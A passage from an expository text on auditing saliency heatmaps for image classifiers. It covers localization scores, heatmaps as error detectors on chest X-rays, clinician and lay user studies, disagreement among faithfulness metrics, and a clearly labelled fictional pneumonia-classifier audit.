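The heatmaps improved most for gradient-based methods, the family used in training. They improved less consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. An auditor who knows that developers trained a network on its gradient heatmaps should therefore check it with a different kind of method.

A real change in the network didn't guarantee more faithful heatmaps. When the background provided a strong shortcut, training on clothing alone made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but all six saliency methods scored lower on faithfulness. The original network's heatmaps could be highly faithful because they showed the shortcut.

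Training on heatmaps can change what a network uses. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images, rewarding it when its heatmaps match marked regions. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when noise covered the foreground, and less when noise covered the background. This is good evidence that the trained model relies more on the foreground, because it comes from changing the images instead of looking at the heatmaps.

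### Do larger networks have better heatmaps?

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters, using five saliency methods on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Heatmaps from larger networks didn't consistently localize better, and those from smaller networks often matched or beat them.

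The raw scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A random ranking would have a rank accuracy roughly equal to the share of the image that the marked region covers.

| Dataset | Average marked area | Rank accuracy across networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

A score of 30% on the pets is therefore about chance level, while 3% on the pneumothorax X-rays is about twice chance level.

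The pneumothorax scores are still very low for networks that detect the condition fairly well. The best networks have an AUC of 0.87, meaning they rank a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without it 87% of the time. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked region, perhaps including chest tubes.

The small size of the region could also explain the low scores. The average pneumothorax outline covers 709 pixels, but one cell of a ResNet's final 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so a Grad-CAM heatmap could point to the correct cell and still get a low score. Cell size doesn't explain the gradient's low scores, because the gradient has a value for every pixel, but gradient heatmaps can be noisy. We can't tell from localization alone whether the network, the saliency method or the small outline caused a low score.

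### When plausibility is useful

Plausibility matters for communication. A radiologist can't discuss thousands of scattered pixels with a colleague, even if the network uses all of them. A readable heatmap of a whole region may be more useful, provided someone has tested whether the network needs that region.

We can also learn something about networks in general from high localization scores. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that if several methods reliably point to the labelled objects, the classifier probably bases much of its decision on those objects. This inference is reasonable when the methods beat simple alternatives, such as pointing at the centre, and don't merely copy the image. The paper also recommends the pointing game as a starting point for choosing a method's settings, but not as the main criterion.

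As Boggust and colleagues point out, localization is a fair test of the saliency method only when we know that the network uses the marked region. Dembinsky and colleagues show how to check this by running the network on images that contain only the object or only the shortcut. Suppose a pneumonia classifier is right 92% of the time when given only the lungs, but only 50% of the time when given only the rest of the image, which is no better than guessing. A heatmap that mostly highlights the area outside the lungs would then be evidence against the saliency method. If the two figures were 80% and 85%, the network could be using either source, and a low localization score wouldn't show that the heatmap was wrong.

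## Do heatmaps help people notice a model's errors?

A doctor who sees a heatmap beside a prediction might notice that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, and reject the prediction. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a study of ultrasound images, warned radiologists that predictions might be unreliable when the heatmap focused beyond the edges of the tumour. This warning helps only if misplaced heatmaps are more common among wrong predictions than among right ones.

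### Testing heatmaps as error detectors

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran the largest test of this idea so far on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one finding, such as an enlarged heart. When a model flagged a finding as present, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site.

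They summarized each heatmap with a number called anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

Software outlines the chest region around the lungs and heart. Enrichment is the region's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image. If the region contains 88% of the attribution and covers 55% of the image, the enrichment is 0.88/0.55 = 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. The division is needed because the chest fills more of the image at some hospitals than at others.

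Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. For the same finding, heatmaps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves error detection at a new hospital.

The first hypothesis held for DenseNet-121. Its heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. ViT-B/16's heatmaps became more concentrated in some cases and less concentrated in others.

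To test the second, they calculated the probability that a random correct flag has higher enrichment than a random wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5. The table compares enrichment with confidence, measured by how far the model's output is from its decision threshold. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

| Site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
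| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The last column tests the third hypothesis. It shows the gain from adding enrichment to a detector that already combines confidence with how well the model's outputs agree for an X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the detector at the NIH and used it unchanged elsewhere. Their confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

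In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags lowered the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Why the relationship reversed

In the NIH data, DenseNet-121's predictions were slightly more often wrong when their heatmaps were more concentrated, after adjusting for confidence and mirror-image agreement. The error detector had therefore learned to treat a concentrated heatmap as a mild warning. It performed worse on the Hanoi data, where predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right.

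Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from a different mix of findings. Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.8 and every flag for a nodule has 1.4. At one hospital, 40% of the heart flags and 60% of the nodule flags are correct, so flags with high enrichment are less likely to be correct. At another hospital, 60% of the heart flags and 40% of the nodule flags are correct, so flags with high enrichment are more likely to be correct. Enrichment can't be used to tell which heart flags are wrong at either hospital, because they all have the same value.

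Enrichment was more useful for findings that the models missed. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled X-rays from the new site, adding enrichment raised the detection score by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two models at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. But a hospital needs local labels to refit the detector, and Chapagai and colleagues suggest using those labels to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores instead.

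The Grad-CAM heatmaps had passed a randomization test. Randomizing the final layer's weights produced heatmaps whose correlation with the originals was only 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16. Even so, enrichment couldn't reliably separate correct flags from wrong ones.

The heatmaps were also less accurate than radiologists at locating findings. On 520 findings at Stanford, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

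Enrichment is a crude summary, since a heatmap centred on the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one centred on the correct lung. A radiologist might notice that difference, but the study had no human readers. Other summaries might work better. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that the entropy of Grad-CAM heatmaps distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones. For monitoring, it would matter whether entropy adds information about errors beyond what the model's confidence already provides.

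### A heatmap made from the score

For networks such as DenseNet-121, a bright heatmap beside a high score largely repeats the evidence behind the score, even though it can look like a second piece of evidence.

The last part of such a network averages each feature map over its grid, multiplies each average by a weight and adds a bias. The class activation map applies the same weights before the averaging, in each cell:

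map value in a cell = Σ over feature maps of (weight × value in that cell)

The logit therefore equals the average of these map values plus the bias. For example, if a 2 × 2 map contains 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the bias is −0.5, the average is 2 and the logit is 1.5. A map containing 0, 0, 0 and 8 gives the same logit. Grad-CAM on this kind of network is the class activation map with negative values set to 0, apart from a constant scale.

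The network computes the score from the map's total, so the total can't be used to confirm the score. The location of the bright cells adds information because the average discards it. Enrichment was indeed almost unrelated to confidence for flagged findings. But Chapagai and colleagues learned little about errors from location, because a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence inside the chest. Heatmaps from ViT-B/16, which doesn't average feature maps in this way, didn't help either.

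### Trust, accuracy and error detection

A person could still see something in a heatmap that a summary number leaves out. Studies with people measure several outcomes, which can move in different directions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 80 of them right, and a user accepts or rejects each one:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
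| Wrong predictions rejected | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 86 |

With heatmaps, the user trusts the model more and makes more correct decisions, but catches fewer of the model's errors. If a study reported only the accuracy of the user's decisions, the heatmaps would look like a success. But the same habit of accepting predictions could do harm if the model were then used in a hospital where it is wrong more often.

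### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan directly tested whether clinicians notice a model's errors. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

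Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows, in percentage points:

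| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even the top of the interval is well short of a full recovery.

For the model biased by age, the heatmaps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones with low density. Clinicians who knew how to read a chest X-ray still didn't make good use of this clue. According to Jabbour, this is because a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it means. Someone who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that bone density indicates age, and that the model may be using age as a shortcut.

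### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much it matters whether the user already suspects a shortcut. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate age groups. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to X-rays from other age groups changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

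An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only X-rays without it, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. On such X-rays, the gradient heatmaps of the two networks had an SSIM of 0.37, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The heatmaps therefore differed, but the difference didn't point to a tag. An engineer would also normally have only one of the two networks, and so couldn't make this comparison.

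Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. For networks that classify dog breeds, Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the normal network, which hardly responded to it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, unless someone also checks whether adding or removing the tag changes the prediction.

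They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and others saw the most influential training images. A third group saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

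| Shown with the predictions | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That is right if success means rejecting the model, but SmoothGrad was still of some use. People who saw its heatmaps rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one, while unwarned people who saw no explanation gave both models a 4. The heatmaps seem to have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong.

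Heatmaps didn't reliably reveal some shortcuts, such as a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about detecting unknown shortcuts, but its evidence comes from comparing explanations, not from users.

### Judging one prediction at a time

Users may not need to find the shortcut if the heatmap helps them tell which predictions to doubt. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 online studies with 50 people each, using Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. Most participants had little experience with machine learning.

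In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction, but no species name. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so their belief is almost worthless as evidence that a prediction is right. If a prediction has a 50% chance of being right, learning that a participant believed it raises the chance to 0.724/(0.724 + 0.672), or about 52%.

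Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, their study had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither a name nor a heatmap would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore shows that people believed many wrong predictions, but not how much the heatmaps contributed.

In a harder task, people saw heatmaps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which species the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time on the images the model got wrong. The heatmaps gave people some help in identifying the model's prediction, but almost no help in telling whether it was wrong.

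Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This criticism matters less for the four-way choice, which has a correct answer.

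### A heatmap that ignored the classifier

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the comparison group that HIVE lacked. They asked 320 people without special expertise whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements:

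| Added to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. The heatmap of the main object comes from software that finds prominent objects without using the classifier. On ImageNet, this heatmap did about as well as the two saliency methods, with no statistically significant differences among the three.

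Heatmaps looked more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match the usual mix in ImageNet, where most predictions are right. A system that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But the object heatmap also beat the automatic system by at least about 6 points, so faithfulness to the classifier can't explain the whole benefit. People may have found it easier to check a label once a heatmap drew their attention to the main object.

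The benefit disappeared for dog breeds, where people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic system. Most people can recognize a highlighted teapot, but few can tell mountain dog breeds apart. On altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept the network's mistakes.

In a small follow-up on ImageNet, even researchers with expertise in machine learning did worse with heatmaps than with similar training images. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7%. In both HIVE and this study, people's judgements had little or no relationship with the heatmaps' localization scores.

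### Studies in which explanations helped

Explanations can improve diagnosis in some settings. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with AI predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

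An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no further gain in accuracy when 116 clinicians received explanations as well as predictions, although the explanations did increase their trust and confidence. Both studies used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so even the positive result doesn't show that a plain heatmap would help.

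*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit for Grad-CAM. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the gain could come from seeing the same scans twice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* isolates the effect of heatmaps better. Participants classify each face unaided, then look at it again. One group sees the AI's prediction the second time, and the other sees the prediction and a heatmap.

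The benefit may also depend on the reader's experience and the form of the explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. It also cites an X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the patient's image led to better accuracy than comparisons with typical examples. Those image-specific explanations also made readers more receptive to the AI's advice, which is dangerous when the advice is wrong.

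Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. They found that heatmaps and similar explanations improved clinicians' perceptions more often than their decisions, and that the effect on over-reliance was unclear. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, which would include the CT study.

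### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers can count the errors people catch only if they know which predictions are wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. In the AI condition, students first gave their own answer and then saw the model's prediction, its confidence and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

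The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the dataset's original labels. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and found 23 of them too ambiguous to judge. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. The students always saw the heatmap together with the prediction, so the study couldn't measure the heatmap's effect separately.

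The panel also found osteoarthritis in five of the 25 knees that the dataset labelled healthy. A model trained on such labels can learn to repeat their mistakes. If the model and the original label both call a diseased knee healthy, a student who correctly disagrees is scored as wrong. The panel's grades aren't fully reliable either, because its three members often disagreed before they discussed the cases.

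## How should an audit combine tests that disagree?

An auditor who runs several of these tests on one heatmap will usually get conflicting results. The tests often measure different things, so an average or a majority vote would hide the conflict. A better approach is to decide in advance what the heatmap is supposed to show and then choose the tests that could prove that claim wrong.

### How far methods disagree

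Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

On ResNet-18, a standard image network, the rankings of individual pixels from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. The rankings of whole image segments from LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90. That agreement doesn't show that LIME and KernelSHAP are right, because both hide segments and record how the network responds, so they share any error that hiding segments causes.

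Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between sensitivity and contribution. On data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

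Counting how many saliency methods agree does not resolve a disagreement between tests, because developers can train a model to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that the developer controls.

### How reliable are the tests?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different judges give similar ratings. They treated each of 10,000 small photographs as a judge that ranks the saliency methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

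α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the observed disagreement is 26 and chance would produce 50, α is 1 − 26/50 = 0.48. This was the highest value for any test in the study, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. A low α could mean the test is noisy or different methods are better on different images. In both cases, the average ranking poorly predicts which method will be best on the next image.

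The order in which Tomsett and colleagues removed pixels also mattered. When they removed the most highlighted pixels first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on what replaced the pixels. When they removed the least highlighted pixels first, an edge detector was among the best and gradient times input came last. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as a warning, not a general verdict.

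Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten tests of saliency methods. They reasoned that a test's results should stay the same after a faint disturbance to the image or the network, and get worse after a disturbance large enough to change the prediction. They combined four measures of this into a score from 0 to 1. These are some results on ImageNet:

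| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping, a relative of the deletion test | 0.698 |
| Weight randomization | 0.697 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 |

Under their formula, a test that always returned the same number would score about 0.5, because its result would not change under either kind of disturbance. Faithfulness correlation scored no higher. A score of 1 is hardly attainable, because one of the four measures is an average p-value, which is around 0.5 when two sets of results differ only by chance.

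The pointing game often failed to react to large disturbances. Hedström and colleagues think this is because the marked object can fill so much of the photograph that even a scrambled heatmap hits it. They also warn that a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing.

Tests still disagree in newer comparisons. Guo and colleagues compared 15 methods on six image tasks. Their own method, DeepFaith, did best overall, but its average rank over the ten metrics was between 2.9 and 4.4, so it often wasn't first. Picard and colleagues checked SRG, a score that other researchers had designed to make rankings depend less on the replacement value. When they included more methods and replacements, the rankings still varied.

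Two tests may conflict because of noise or, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, because they measure different things. An auditor can often tell which by splitting the images in half and running both tests on each half. If the conflict appears in only one half, it may be noise. If it appears in both, more images are unlikely to resolve it, and the auditor has to ask which test fits the claim being audited.

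### Tuning a heatmap to the tests

A developer can also train a network, called an explainer, to produce heatmaps that score well. DeepFaith uses its ten metrics at three stages. First, Guo and colleagues generate heatmaps with existing methods and discard any that falls below a cutoff on any metric. They then train the explainer to imitate the remaining heatmaps and to give regions attributions that correlate with how far the classifier's score falls when those regions are removed. Finally, they use the same ten metrics to compare the explainer with other methods.

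The explainer's good results show that the training worked, including on new images. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness in general, because all ten metrics involve altering the input, so the same mistakes could raise the scores on all of them.

Once trained, DeepFaith produces heatmaps without access to the classifier. This makes it fast: on one task it took 2.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 104 for Integrated Gradients. But if a hospital updates its classifier and keeps the old explainer, the heatmaps for the same X-rays won't change. A randomization test would be meaningless unless the tester also retrained the explainer.

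In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer directly on deletion and insertion scores. Because the explainer could learn pixel-level tricks, they have it rank regions during training, and they vary the grid that defines those regions.

A model can also be tuned to the tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that making text classifiers treat masked inputs differently from ordinary ones gives their explanations near-perfect faithfulness scores without improving the explanations.

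Explanations tuned to score well on some metrics can still be useful. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches for explanations that score best on two metrics, then checks them on four others. Among six methods, the search ranked first on one of these four, third on two and fourth on one. An audit should likewise include at least one test that the developer didn't use for tuning.

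### A worked audit: the claim and the plan

The following audit is fictional, including all its numbers. A hospital has a network that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its engineers want to use Grad-CAM heatmaps to look for shortcuts. They write down the claim first:

"The heatmap highlights regions that the pneumonia score depends on. If the network relies on a small object outside the lungs, such as a hospital's marker, the heatmap will usually highlight it."

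Before running any tests, they also write down what would stop the audit and what they could say after a pass.

| Step | What would stop the audit | What a pass allows them to say |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No possible result would count against it | Nothing yet |
| Specification | A second engineer can't reproduce the heatmaps | "Others can recompute these heatmaps." |
| Randomization | The outputs change but the heatmaps don't | "The heatmaps depend on the network's weights." |
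| Deletion | No clear lead over the controls with either replacement | "On average, the score depends more on highlighted regions than on random ones." |
| Insertion | Nothing, because the claim doesn't say that highlighted regions are enough | "On average, highlighted regions restore the score faster than random ones." |
| Stability | The highlight often moves when the score doesn't | "Faint noise rarely moves the highlight to another region." |
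| Planted shortcut | The heatmaps miss a marker that the network uses | "Heatmaps for networks of this type usually reveal a small marker." |

If deletion succeeds with only one replacement, the audit continues, but the report has to name that replacement.

The engineers record the specification using Sarpong and Commey's checklist. They explain the pneumonia logit, use the last convolutional layer, set negative values to 0 and enlarge the 14 × 14 grid smoothly. A second engineer's heatmaps at first correlate at only 0.84 with the originals, because the software reads the layer before its final normalization. After the engineers add this detail to the specification, the correlation rises to 1.00.

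### Controls and results

The test set has 400 flagged X-rays from 400 patients. The engineers compare Grad-CAM with four controls:

- *Random blobs* are as smooth as the Grad-CAM heatmaps, so smoothness alone can't explain a lead.
- An *edge map* shows how well outlines do without the network.
- *Another patient's heatmap* shows how much comes from highlighting the same place every time.
- *RISE* uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It provides a second opinion, not the correct answer.

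Jia and colleagues' wafer study shows why another patient's heatmap is useful for comparison. For one network, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same corner of every wafer, whatever the fault. On chest X-rays, a fixed highlight over the lungs could score better than random blobs just because many of the blobs fall outside the body.

The engineers run deletion and insertion with two replacements, heavy blur and healthy tissue from a generative model. The table shows each heatmap's lead over random blobs in area under the curve, so higher is better for both tests. A heatmap passes a test only if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the threshold the engineers set in advance.

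| Test | Grad-CAM (95% interval) | Controls | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, correlation | 1.00 | – | Above 0.99 | Pass, after a correction |
| Random weights, rank correlation with original | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | RISE 0.06; edge map 1.00 | Below 0.20 | Pass |
| Deletion, blur | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.22) | RISE 0.21; other patient 0.07; edge map 0.02 | Above 0.05, and ahead of both the edge map and the other patient | Pass |
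| Deletion, healthy tissue | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | RISE 0.11; other patient 0.06; edge map 0.01 | Same | Pass |
| Insertion, blur | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) | RISE 0.12; other patient 0.05; edge map 0.04 | Same | Pass |
| Insertion, healthy tissue | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | RISE 0.05; other patient 0.02; edge map 0.03 | Same | Inconclusive |
| Faint noise, highlight stays in same region | 93% (90% to 95%) | RISE 88% | Above 85% | Pass |
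| Planted marker highlighted | 78% (70% to 86%) | RISE 88%; Grad-CAM on normal networks 4% | Above 60%, and below 10% on normal networks | Pass |
| Planted exposure, change in lungs' share of heatmap | −2 points (−6 to 2) | RISE −1 point | A change of over 10 points | Fail |

For the last two rows, the engineers train ten new networks on X-rays in which every pneumonia case has a marker, ten on X-rays in which every pneumonia case is brighter, and ten on ordinary X-rays. To confirm that the first two groups use their shortcuts, the engineers add the marker to healthy X-rays or brighten them, and check that the score rises.

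### Reading the results

Grad-CAM's lead is larger than RISE's when the replacement is healthy tissue and smaller when it is blur, so the engineers don't call either method more faithful. Their claim survives because Grad-CAM beats the random blobs, the edge map and the other patient's heatmap with both replacements.

The insertion results disagree too. One possible reason is that many patients have signs of pneumonia in several places. Random blobs soon restore one of them, and that may be enough to bring back the score, so highlighting the right region gives little advantage. This conflict doesn't affect the claim, but the auditor can't conclude that a highlighted region is enough for the network's decision.

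The exposure result shows a limitation of the heatmap. A change in brightness affects the whole image, so the heatmap has no particular place to highlight. The engineers have to look for this kind of shortcut another way, for example by brightening X-rays and seeing whether the score changes.

Averages can also hide differences between patients. In the deletion test with blur, Grad-CAM leads random blobs by 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40. With 400 patients, the standard error is 0.40/√400 = 0.02, which gives the narrow interval in the table. But Grad-CAM beats random blobs on only 268 of the 400 X-rays, or 67%.

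The interval for the planted marker is wider because it depends on only ten networks. Their detection rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which gives an interval of 70% to 86%. If the engineers treated all 4,000 heatmaps as independent, they would get a misleadingly narrow interval of 77% to 79%. Jia and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own intervals, because their 594 measurements for each type of network come from only three training runs.

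The engineers conclude: "On average, these heatmaps highlight regions that the pneumonia score depends on. For networks of this type, they usually reveal reliance on a small marker, but they don't reveal reliance on exposure."

### When the claim is about one patient

Suppose a doctor wants to use the same heatmap to justify one decision, claiming that the network flagged a patient's X-ray because of the patch in the right lung. The audit doesn't support this claim, because its main results are averages. The reproduction and randomization tests still matter, but the engineers also have to test this patient's X-ray directly.

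The X-ray has a score of 0.83, and the network flags anything above 0.50. The heatmap highlights only the right lung.

| Version of the X-ray | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | Yes |
| Right patch alone, on healthy lungs | 0.71 | Yes |
| Right patch replaced with healthy tissue | 0.66 | Yes |
| Right and left patches both replaced | 0.22 | No |

The right patch is enough to make the network flag the X-ray, but the network would have flagged it without that patch. The doctor's explanation is incomplete, and a better one would mention both lungs. Insertion didn't matter for the debugging claim, but it is central here because it tests whether a region is enough.

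The engineers should also repeat the test with another realistic replacement and check whether faint noise moves the highlight on this X-ray. If the second replacement changes which versions are flagged, they shouldn't offer the heatmap as the reason for the decision. The planted marker matters less now, because they can cover any marker on this X-ray and see whether the score changes.

Changing the tests this way fits Shanklin and colleagues' view that an explanation's purpose should guide the choice of test. But the engineers should choose the new tests before seeing the results, or they could keep changing the claim until the heatmap passes.

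### Is such an audit worth the cost?

A hospital might object that after all this work, one result is inconclusive and another is a failure. RISE alone needs 400 × 4,000 = 1.6 million runs of the network, and another 1.6 million for the randomized version. Training 30 networks could take even more computation. The tests may also be unreliable, and a new version of the classifier would need a new audit.

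The objection is strongest when the hospital already suspects a particular shortcut, because engineers can then test for it without a heatmap. To check for a marker, they can cover it on 400 X-rays and run the network 400 more times.

An audit is easier to justify when people will use the heatmaps on thousands of X-rays to look for problems they haven't thought of. The engineers can also limit the computing by starting with the steps that need little of it, which are reproducing the heatmaps and randomizing the weights with Grad-CAM. If either step clearly fails, they don't have to train 30 networks.

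An inconclusive result is still useful if it changes what the hospital says or does. In this audit, the insertion result means the hospital can't tell doctors that the highlighted region was enough for the flag, and the exposure result means the engineers should test brightness directly. If the hospital can't run the tests that its claim requires, it can make a weaker claim or leave the heatmap out.
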